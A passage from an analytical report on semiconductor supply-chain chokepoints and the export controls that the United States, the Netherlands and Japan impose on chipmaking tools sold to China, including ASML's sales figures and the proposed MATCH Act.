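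Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) reported that Toshiki Kawai, Tokyo Electron's chief executive, expected the company's technical lead over Chinese rivals to widen. Any chief executive would probably tell investors that, but it is consistent with Naura's growth, because a Chinese factory may prefer a worse machine whose supply no foreign government can cut off.

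Some products within this category are still chokepoints. According to Envalith, Tokyo Electron has the entire market for machines that do one kind of etching used in the newest transistors, which have a gate on all sides. TSMC needs these machines for its 2-nanometre chips. SMIC doesn't make such transistors yet, so denying it the machines would have little effect now. A government that wants an effective control has to pick out particular machines, because China can replace some etching machines but not others.

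#### Inspection

KLA sells more than half of the world's inspection and measuring machines. A factory could operate with worse ones, but it would take longer to find out why its chips were failing, which is expensive for a company whose yields are already low. ASML and several Japanese firms also make them. ASML reports that the Dutch government has required export licences for certain types of these machines since January 2025.

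Lasertec, a Japanese company, has the narrowest of these monopolies. It makes nearly all the machines for inspecting EUV masks, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry. Nikon sells components for EUV equipment and expects demand to grow because chipmakers have begun installing mask inspection systems in their main factories. But Lasertec's monopoly adds almost nothing to efforts to restrict China, because a company without an EUV machine has no EUV masks to inspect.

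#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component rather than a tool, may be China's most severe shortage. Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese output of AI chips to depend on the supply of memory even if SMIC makes as many logic dies as the most optimistic forecasts suggest. Huawei has been using up the foreign HBM it stockpiled before American rules cut off the supply.

China's best hope for a domestic supplier of HBM is CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. CXMT's share of world DRAM capacity has risen from 10% to more than 16% since 2024, and its ordinary products are two or three years behind the best. It aimed to start mass-producing HBM3, the kind used in the H100, in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues consider its ability to do so unproven. If it succeeds, HBM will start to fail the replacement test, though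 an early Chinese product would still trail the memory in Nvidia's current chips.

HBM stacks are small and easy to hide, unlike lithography machines. But the three makers sell mostly to a few large customers, so a large order from an unfamiliar buyer would stand out.

### Materials that are hard to police

Photoresist is a chokepoint in theory because a few Japanese companies make around 90% of the advanced kinds, and each recipe takes years to develop and then many months to test in the customer's factory. However, it is difficult to stop those companies from selling it to China.

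Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a month and coats each one 30 times with advanced photoresist, using 2 millilitres per coat. It needs 1,200 litres a month, which would fit in one lorry. Factories that make older chips with immersion machines can use the same photoresist and buy it legally. An official in Tokyo can't tell from an order where the bottles will end up. The Japanese government would have to rely on distributors and customers to report honestly, or also cut off the factories making older chips and lose much more trade.

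Most kinds of advanced photoresist keep for months rather than years, even in cold storage, so a factory can't rely on a large stockpile. If Japan did manage to stop the supply, it would disrupt Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines would.

Japan has tried something similar once, against South Korea. In July 2019, during a political dispute, it began requiring individual licences to export three materials, including EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in etching and cleaning. South Korean chip production never stopped. Samsung reportedly bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and South Korean firms began making more of their own hydrogen fluoride. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode shows that a maker's foreign subsidiaries can undermine its government's controls, and that a threat alone can prompt customers to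 look for substitutes. It doesn't prove that a real embargo would fail, since Japan kept granting licences.

Mask blanks, the coated plates onto which a mask maker writes the chip's pattern, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. One set of masks can print many thousands of wafers, so a chipmaker needs few blanks. Blanks for immersion DUV also have many lawful buyers.

Silicon wafers do not meet the earlier criteria for a chokepoint. Besides the two Japanese leaders, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea make them in large quantities, as do several Chinese firms. The best wafers still come from outside China, and a sudden cut-off would lower Chinese chipmakers' yields for a while. But a blank wafer for an AI chip is much like one for a phone chip, and four governments would have to enforce a ban that China could probably work around within a few years.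 Wafers are close to the ordinary commodities that Farrell and Newman left out of their theory.

### The suppliers inside an ASML machine

ASML itself depends on chokepoints. It buys about 80% of its components and materials, by value, from other companies. According to TrendForce, an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, of which ASML makes about 15%, and ASML's supplier network includes more than 5,150 companies. ASML could replace many of these suppliers, but a few are as hard for it to replace as ASML is for TSMC.

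The clearest case is Carl Zeiss SMT, in Oberkochen, Germany. It is the sole supplier of ASML's lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells investors that if Zeiss stopped production for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML depends on Zeiss for immersion machines as well as EUV, because it has used Zeiss optics in all its lithography systems since the late 1980s.

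Trumpf, near Stuttgart, supplies the lasers that strike the tin droplets. heise online's *Lithography systems* cites Trumpf and Zeiss as a reason ASML can increase its output only gradually. The light sources come largely from San Diego, California, where ASML has a factory it acquired with the American company Cymer in 2013. ASML also manufactures in Wilton, Connecticut.

These suppliers make ASML even harder to copy. A Chinese rival can't buy mirrors from Zeiss, so it has to develop the equivalent of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, along with many smaller specialists, before it can assemble a competitive EUV machine. They also give several governments some power over ASML's sales:

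| Government | What it can stop | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Exports of finished machines and parts from ASML's main factories | Nikon can supply some immersion machines |
| United States | Exports of light sources and other parts from California and Connecticut | Stopping them would also hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| Germany | Direct exports of Zeiss and Trumpf parts to countries outside the EU | Most goods move freely from Germany to the Netherlands |

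The Dutch government has the most precise control, because it can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same model for China. The American and German governments control parts, and ASML uses the same parts in machines for all its customers. If Washington stopped light sources from leaving San Diego, ASML couldn't finish machines for anyone, including the companies that make chips for Nvidia. To block only China, Washington has to attach conditions to what ASML does with the parts, which means claiming authority over a Dutch company's sales.

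Germany's veto is the weakest in practice. Companies can generally ship goods within the EU without an export licence, so the German government cannot easily stop Zeiss from delivering to ASML. It does control exports from Germany to China. In November 2025, the EU added immersion DUV machines and some other equipment to its common control list, so companies now need a licence to export them from any member state.

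China also has a partial veto, because ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earths, metals whose mining and processing China dominates. Foreign Affairs summarises a later article by Farrell and Newman as arguing that China has begun to use chokepoints of its own. In 2025 China announced export restrictions on certain rare earths and on some foreign-made products containing them, then suspended the restrictions for a year under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. But the suspension ran only until 10 November 2026, and new sources of magnets take years to develop.

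## How the Netherlands and Japan came to limit their sales to China

The American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron for many orders in China. If a government stops its own toolmaker from selling there, a foreign rival can take over the sales, which is known as backfilling. The United States therefore needed Japan to act as well. It needed the Dutch government because no American company makes lithography machines that an advanced chip factory could use.

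### Why each government wants the other to go first

Suppose countries A and B each have one maker of etching machines, and the machines are about equally good. China buys 100 a year at $10 million each, half from each country. If A bans the sales, its company loses $500 million a year in sales. B's company has spare capacity for 40 more machines, so China still gets 90. If B bans them too, China gets only what its own toolmakers can supply.

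Suppose also that each government values keeping a machine out of China at $8 million, whoever made it. The table adds that security value to each country's sales, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Machines China gets | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | 100 | 500 + 0 = 500 | 500 + 0 = 500 |
| Only A stops | 90 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 900 + 80 = 980 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 + 800 = 800 | 0 + 800 = 800 |

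Both governments prefer a joint ban to no ban. But once A has stopped selling, B does better by continuing to sell than by joining the ban. Even if B plans to join eventually, each month of delay brings its company another $75 million in sales. A can foresee this, so it wants B to commit first, and B has the same reason to wait for A.

The result depends on how much each government values keeping a machine out of China. Above $5 million per machine, both prefer a joint ban to none. Above $10 million, B would follow A without further persuasion. But A wouldn't stop selling alone unless it valued each machine kept out at more than $50 million, because its ban costs $500 million and keeps out only ten machines. The government that cares most about the restriction is therefore likely to move first and then press the others, which is roughly what the United States did in 2022.

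The example fits etching and deposition tools, but not EUV machines, which the Dutch government could keep out of China by itself.

### COCOM and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the Western allies dealt with backfilling through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950 to 1994, this informal body in Paris kept shared lists of goods that members, including Japan and most of NATO, would not freely sell to communist countries. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to those countries, so no government could lawfully let its companies pick up a sale that another had refused.

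Companies could still cheat. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

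The case became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The next year Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports. COCOM had a common list and a veto, but it had still depended on Japanese and Norwegian officials to check what their countries' companies shipped.

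COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is much weaker. Its 42 members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, and none can veto another's. Adding an item to the list requires consensus, and Russia is a member. In *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote that the Netherlands would propose controls on chipmaking tools at Wassenaar, but that she thought the chance of consensus was small because Russia could block them.

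That also ruled out the usual route into European law, by which the EU automatically adopts whatever Wassenaar members agree on. The minister instead used a provision that lets an EU country keep its own control list. Other member states can copy such a list, but none had yet done so under the new rules. She doubted that many would, because few make this equipment.

### The EUV licence and the American rules of 2022

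The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) dates the restriction to 2019. Reuters reported in 2020 that the government had let ASML's licence for a Chinese customer lapse after a long American campaign that included a briefing for the Dutch prime minister.

This was a relatively small concession. ASML had not yet delivered an EUV machine to China, so no Chinese factory relied on one, and customers elsewhere wanted as many as it could build. ASML could still sell China everything else it made, including its best immersion machines.

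On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further, with a rule that restricted the supply of American tools, and help from American engineers, to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For processors and other logic chips, the rule covered the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything newer. Leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) later called it a "landmark rule" but asked for a stricter one.

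The rules applied to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but Tokyo Electron and ASML could still sell most of what they made outside the United States. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that Washington should have coordinated better with its allies. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, he said Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the rules would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm.

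### What the three governments agreed in 2023

National Law Review describes months of talks in which Washington tried to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions. The talks were largely secret. In December 2022 a Dutch newspaper reported that the government had agreed to limit exports, and members of parliament asked what the country would get in return. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister referred them to an earlier letter and a confidential briefing.

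American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in late January 2023, but their governments published no text, so outsiders have to infer what they agreed from the rules that followed.

The Dutch government moved first. Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March promised "surgical" controls on the most advanced immersion machines and some deposition tools, but didn't mention China. A day later, five weeks after the understanding, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan had not yet decided and would act "in light of developments in the Netherlands", LexBlog reports.

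#### Japan's list

Japan issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment. *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024), a summary from the International Energy Agency, lists 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

Exporters need a licence to send the listed machines to any destination, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that the procedure is simpler for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan but not China. Japanese companies could still sell China machines below the technical thresholds without a licence, including much of what a factory needs to make older chips. Tokyo Electron also had more than nine months between the American rules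 and the Japanese ones to sell the newly listed machines.

#### The Dutch licence rule

The Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023. The government gazette printed it as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). A lithography machine that uses 193 nm light needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- It can print features of 45 nm or smaller, calculated with k1 at 0.25.
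- Its overlay error is no more than 1.50 nm. This is the misalignment between a new pattern and one that the same machine has already printed on the wafer.

The first condition covers all modern immersion machines, since their limit at that k1 is 36 nm. The second separates the newer models from the older ones. The second is a sensible test because a chipmaker without EUV has to use repeated exposures, which work only if the patterns line up. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) says that the order covered its NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and that the only other ASML systems the Dutch government controlled were its EUV machines.

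The order also covered the thin films that protect EUV masks, three kinds of deposition tool, and related parts and software. The government expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. The minister said she had drafted the order as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting chip production elsewhere (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

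The best immersion machines continued to reach China for a few more months because ASML held a licence to ship them in 2023. Shortly before the end of that year, the Dutch government partly revoked the licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says this affected a small number of Chinese customers. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Washington had pressed for the revocation, and dates the formal ban on these models to 1 January 2024, almost 15 months after the American rules.

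### The older immersion machines

The models just below the Dutch threshold, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, can also make 7-nanometre chips. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over them because they contain American parts, and required a licence to send them to certain advanced Chinese factories. ASML expected this to affect a limited number of factories (*Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*, 2023). Other Chinese buyers could still order the machines.

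Dutch members of parliament objected that the United States had changed the rules on its own, The Next Web (2023) reported. Schreinemacher replied that the Netherlands had objected in broad terms but that Washington was free to act on its own security analysis, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. She agreed to raise the matter with the EU but warned that some member states had little interest in discussing it.

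In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models. Its announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), cited growing security risks. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called it a "technical change" with no expected effect on sales. The licence requirement now applied to every customer outside the EU, but officials would decide case by case. China's purchases show that they still let ordinary factories buy.

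The Netherlands next expanded its controls in April 2025, adding certain measuring and inspection machines. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), named after Schreinemacher's successor, says the expansion covers a very limited number of technologies and isn't an export ban. Companies could still sell other measuring equipment without a licence, along with dry lithography machines, which print the less demanding layers. By then the United States had exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new rule on foreign-made tools because they had similar controls.

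### What China bought in the meantime

China's share of ASML's sales rose steeply while the governments were negotiating and writing their rules, and it remained high afterwards.

| Year | China's share of ASML's lithography machines, by number | China's share of ASML's machine sales, by value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | 14% |
| 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| 2024 | 59% | 41% |
| 2025 | Not available | 33% |

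The shares by number come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report based on sales data from the five largest toolmakers. The shares by value for 2024 and 2025 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, and the earlier ones from ASML's annual results. China's share is lower by value than by number because China can't buy EUV machines, the most expensive ones.

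Stockpiling before the controls took effect explains only part of the increase. Chipmakers elsewhere postponed orders in 2023, and ASML used the freed capacity to work through a backlog of Chinese orders. Almost half of its sales in the third quarter of that year went to China (Fan 2024, *ASML Says Blocked Export Permit to Affect Few Chinese Clients*).

China's smaller share in 2025 also makes the fall in its purchases look larger than it was. ASML's *Financial performance* reports machine sales of €21.8 billion in 2024 and €24.5 billion in 2025. China's share of those sales was worth about €8.9 billion in 2024 and €8.1 billion in 2025, a decrease of only about a tenth. Its share fell by more because other customers bought more EUV machines.

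In January 2026 ASML expected China's share to drop to about 20% of total sales that year, including services (Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*). At the time it forecast total sales of €34 to 39 billion, which implied roughly €7.3 billion from China. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected €44 to 45 billion. If the 20% still holds, China will spend about €8.9 billion, not far below the €10.2 billion it spent on machines and services in 2024. ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. In July 2025 it forecast a share of about 25% for that year, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026), but the actual share was 33%.

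Immersion machines matter most for advanced chips. The Select Committee found that China bought 45% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML sold 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, so about 146 went to China. That is roughly two fifths of the 350 that @lithos_graphein estimates are now running there. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, but orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Buyers said they wanted these machines for factories making less advanced chips. The committee warns that Chinese companies can move them to other factories or use them to make more advanced chips than they declared.

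#### Sales to companies on American lists

China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and provided 39% of their revenue. TrendForce (2025), citing the committee, gives China's share as 44% at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam Research, 41% at KLA and 36% at ASML.

The committee also measured tool sales to Chinese companies that were on a US government list at the time, such as the Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Most of these sales were lawful, and the committee didn't look for violations.

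| Seller | Sales to listed companies in 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | $0.79 billion | Down 56% |
| Tokyo Electron and ASML | $4.21 billion | More than tripled |

Backfilling among these customers probably came to no more than about $1.23 billion in 2024, the amount Tokyo Electron sold them. ASML accounts for the other $2.98 billion of the $4.21 billion, but most of what it sells is lithography equipment, for which its customers had no American alternative. Tokyo Electron does compete with the American firms, but it already had business with some of these customers, so the amount of backfilling may have been much less.

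The increase is also exaggerated because companies were added to the lists. YMTC was added to the Entity List in December 2022, so nearly all its purchases that year count as sales to an unlisted company, while its purchases in 2023 and 2024 count as sales to a listed one. But the additions can't explain why the American firms' sales fell, and the difference between the two groups is what supports the committee's complaint about unequal rules.

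American controls also had gaps. Lam Research's sales to companies on Washington's lists at the time fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects the new customers were standing in for the old ones. Washington also approved 149 of the 262 applications that two toolmakers made to supply SMIC or its affiliates, probably for less advanced equipment.

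### Two readings of the record

The Select Committee concludes that piecemeal controls let China build up its factories with foreign tools. It wants Washington to press the Netherlands and Japan for countrywide bans on selling chipmaking tools to China, including older immersion machines, and to claim authority over their companies' products if the two governments refuse. ASML's statements to investors support this conclusion, since the company said in March 2023, June 2023, January 2024 and September 2024 that it expected no material effect on its sales. By trying to spare their industry, Dutch ministers left China able to buy most of what it wanted.

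The controls look more successful when judged by what China failed to get. China has no EUV machine from ASML, seven years after the Dutch government withheld the licence, and it has been unable to buy the best immersion machines since 2024. The committee itself credits the Netherlands and ASML with "a great service" to allied security for keeping EUV out of China, and it found that China's capacity to make advanced logic chips had grown only slowly. The Netherlands and Japan achieved this under their own laws, with their own officials checking exports, and without a serious break with Washington. China's retaliation was also limited. Around the time Japan's rules took effect, China announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Nordot describes the curbs as an apparent response to the American restrictions.

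The favourable reading is convincing for EUV, where one government could act before China had bought any of the machines. For immersion machines the committee has the better case, because China bought about 146 of them in the two years after the United States acted. But the allies weren't solely responsible for those sales. When the United States claimed authority over the NXT:1980i in October 2023, its restrictions covered only sales to certain advanced factories, so other buyers in China could still purchase it.

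## How US law reaches tools made abroad, and what the MATCH Act would add

ASML assembles the NXT:1980i in the Netherlands and ships it to China under a Dutch licence. The US Commerce Department's export regulations can still apply to the machine in three ways: through the American parts inside it (the de minimis rule), through the American technology used to make it or its components (the foreign direct product rule), and through the Americans who install and repair it (the limits on "US persons"). An NXT:1980i that ASML has sold to a factory in Shanghai can show how each of these works.

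### American parts inside the machine

The United States controls its own goods wherever they are. If a light source made in San Diego needs a licence to go to China, it needs one whether it leaves from California or from a warehouse in Rotterdam. Once a foreign company builds the part into a larger product, the de minimis rule determines whether American authority extends to the whole product:

US share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished machine

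For China the ordinary threshold is 25%, counting only parts that would need a licence to go to China on their own. Suppose the scanner sells for $70 million and contains $10 million of such parts, mainly the light source. The US share would be about 14%, so ASML would need no American licence under the ordinary rule. The real share isn't public, but it is probably below 25%, because Washington had to write a special rule to reach this machine.

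The October 2023 rule lowered the threshold to zero for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when they were going to a factory that makes advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough to require an American licence. ASML therefore needed a licence if the Shanghai factory made 7-nanometre processors, but still didn't need one if it made chips for washing machines.

The rule also exempted the machine if the exporting country had put it on its own control list. The Dutch government added it to its list in September 2024, so the American licence requirement lapsed. From then on, ASML needed only a Dutch licence, whichever factory was buying.

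### American technology behind the machine

The foreign direct product rule covers a product made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment came from such technology. The value of the product's parts doesn't matter. The basic rule is decades old and was narrow for most of that time. In 2020, the Commerce Department broadened it into a powerful tool against Huawei.

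Huawei was already on the Entity List, but it designed its own processors and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, so the listing hardly affected its chip supply. In May 2020 the Commerce Department claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. In August it extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, if Huawei was going to receive them.

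TSMC couldn't run its factories without machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It took no new orders from Huawei after the May rule and stopped shipping in mid-September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Part of that drop came from selling Honor, a phone brand, but the lack of advanced chips had badly damaged Huawei's phone business and was the reason for the sale.

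The Huawei case is the best evidence that Washington can control what a foreign company sells, but it has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, Huawei had 120 days to collect chips already in production, and it built up a large stock. Second, the rule works only when the seller knows who the real buyer is. Years later, investigators found dies from TSMC in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered matching dies, and TSMC said it hadn't known they would go to Huawei.

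### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

In December 2024 the Commerce Department applied the same idea to chipmaking tools. One part of the new rule covers the more advanced tools sent anywhere in China, and another covers a wider range of tools sent to certain companies on the Entity List. Under both parts, a foreign-made tool is covered if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Nearly every chip factory uses some, and an immersion machine contains many chips, so the scanner for Shanghai easily meets this test.

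ASML's machine is exempt from the US licensing rule because of the country it is exported from. The Commerce Department exempted tools exported from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. If ASML shipped the same machine from a warehouse in South Korea, it would probably need an American licence.

Washington got some allied help in return for this exemption. In July 2024, news that the US government was considering such a rule helped push ASML's shares down by about a tenth in a day. Seven weeks later the Dutch government took over the licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and in early 2025 it announced its controls on measuring and inspection machines. The Dutch might have done this anyway, but the timing suggests that the threat of the rule helped. Washington also got help from Dutch and Japanese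 customs officers, who can check a shipment before it leaves.

In return, the Dutch and Japanese governments kept the right to decide which machines their companies could sell and to whom. They used that right to let ordinary Chinese factories keep buying machines.

### Americans who work on the machine

The limits on US persons cover American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. Since October 2022, these people and companies have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if every machine and part involved is foreign.

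When the rule came out, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what they were allowed to do. A year later the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in most allied countries. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore repair the Shanghai scanner without a US licence, but would need one if the Chinese factory hired them directly. The exemption covers only individuals, not ASML's American subsidiaries.

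The three routes together give quite different results for the same machine:

| What happens | American licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships the scanner from the Netherlands to a factory making older chips | No | The US share is below 25%, and the Netherlands is exempt from the direct product rule |
| ASML ships it to an advanced factory in early 2024 | Yes | The zero threshold applied |
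| ASML ships it to an advanced factory today | No | The Netherlands now controls the machine itself |
| ASML ships it from South Korea today | Probably | South Korea isn't exempt |
| A spare light source goes from San Diego to an advanced factory | Yes | The part is American |
| An American engineer from ASML repairs the scanner | No | ASML is based in an allied country |

Most of the "no" answers depend on exceptions that the Commerce Department made and could withdraw without a new law. The MATCH Act would require it to withdraw them if the allies don't adopt equivalent controls.

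### What the MATCH Act would require

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The argument for the act is that American toolmakers face limits in China that their foreign rivals don't. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign-policy group, points to the hundreds of immersion machines China has imported from the Netherlands. But it overstates the gap when it describes Dutch and Japanese companies as free of the restrictions on American ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments have both had controls since 2023, and American toolmakers still sell a great deal in China.

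Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). The Senate bill, S. 4281, followed on 13 April with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

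#### Which tools count as chokepoints

Under both bills, the Commerce and State Departments have 60 days to list the tools that China can't yet make well enough for itself. Some tools are on the list from the start, including every immersion DUV machine, the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM, machines that etch storage chips at very low temperatures, and machines that deposit cobalt wiring. The House bill covers immersion machines regardless of their overlay accuracy, so it drops the distinction the Dutch made in 2023 between newer and older ones.

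For other tools, officials have to compare Chinese products with the market leader's. Under the House bill, the test is whether China makes a comparable tool "in high volume". Under the Senate bill, Chinese makers must be able to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets, such as Russia and Iran, and chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the leading one. If the targeted countries need 1,000 etching machines of some type a year, a Chinese industry that could make 700 fails the Senate test. An industry that could make all 1,000 would also fail if SMIC would accept the machines but Intel wouldn't.

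This definition of a chokepoint is much looser than one based on whether China could manage without the product. Many of the etching and deposition machines that Naura and AMEC already supply to Chinese factories would probably stay on the list.

#### Which Chinese companies the bills name

Both bills single out five chipmakers and chip designers: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, which makes mainly older chips. The operative clauses name only Huawei and Hua Hong, and cover the other three by reference to a 2022 defence law. The House bill's introduction also lists ten Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, AMEC and Kingsemi.

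The bills treat the factories of all these companies, and of every other Chinese toolmaker, as "covered facilities". Any other Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips is also covered. The clause extends to companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named firms, even if their factories are outside China. Read literally, it could cut off a European manufacturer that does joint research with Huawei.

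#### What the ban covers

A listed tool couldn't go to any buyer in China, except a factory that a foreign company already owns and operates there. For covered facilities, the ban would extend beyond listed tools to nearly everything American law can reach. Under both bills, that includes foreign products with any controlled American content and products containing chips "presumptively" made with American technology. A Japanese pump with an electronic controller would probably qualify. Naura and AMEC would therefore be unable to buy foreign components for their own machines or complete foreign machines.

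The ban also applies to servicing, which the bills define to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. As introduced, the bills would have officials refuse licences to service listed tools anywhere in the country outside the exempt foreign-owned factories. That would affect most of the roughly 350 immersion machines now running in China.

#### What happens after 150 days

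The State and Commerce Departments would immediately start negotiating with the allies for the same restrictions under Dutch, Japanese and other laws. The allies would have 150 days, and officials could extend that once, by up to 90 days, if a government was taking concrete steps to comply.

If an allied government hadn't adopted the controls by then, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on that country's exports. It could claim authority over the machines directly, or forbid foreign toolmakers to use American components in machines for China. Washington could lift its controls if the ally later adopted them, but would have to restore them within 60 days if the ally then weakened its own.

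This would change nearly every "no" in the table to "yes" for the scanner bound for Shanghai. ASML would need an American licence to ship it to any Chinese-owned factory, and officials would refuse the licence.

The delay gives China time to stock up, a risk that both bills refer to in the clause on extensions. China bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024. At that rate, it could buy about 37 more in 150 days if the Dutch government continued to approve the sales.

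### How the versions differ

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill within three weeks. On 20 April Baumgartner proposed a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Two days later the committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced | Baumgartner's substitute |
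|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list tools | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Applications to sell | Officials refuse them | Officials refuse them | Officials normally refuse them |
| Servicing | Officials refuse licences | Officials refuse licences | Licence required, no clear rule on refusal |
| Companies named in the operative clauses | Huawei and Hua Hong, plus SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference, if US rules already restricted them in January 2026 |
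| Washington acts against an ally | Automatically at the deadline | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Automatically at the deadline |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The change on servicing may matter most. Under the substitute, an ASML engineer would need a licence to repair a machine at SMIC, but officials could grant it. A later clause on annual reports would require officials to review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the same presumption of refusal that applies to sales. If the clause survives, its meaning will probably depend on who runs the Commerce Department.

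The substitute no longer singles out Huawei, but Huawei's factories would still be covered if they make advanced chips. Hua Hong benefits more because its ordinary factories would no longer be covered, though they still couldn't buy listed tools. The substitute keeps every immersion machine on the list, apparently by citing an existing entry in the American regulations and removing its overlay limit. It automatically includes the other tools named in the original only if they come under the regulations' main entries for advanced equipment.

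The Senate bill is gentler in that it treats a negotiated agreement as the best outcome and requires officials to consider "positive incentives" for allies. Before they impose controls, officials must also certify for each country that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would harm American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch could delay that certification, although the bill sets a deadline.

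Baumgartner's substitute also protects American toolmakers through a clause under which nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that the allies don't match in practice. But another clause requires the Commerce Department to complete its controls on American-made tools within 240 days, whatever the allies do. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to match the US controls and Washington failed to make their companies comply, Applied Materials and Lam Research could cite the first clause to argue against restrictions on their own sales.

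All versions of the MATCH Act would limit the president's freedom. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, no future administration could unilaterally reverse the controls the act preserves. The five-year limit in the House versions makes this restriction less permanent.

### From committee to the defence bill

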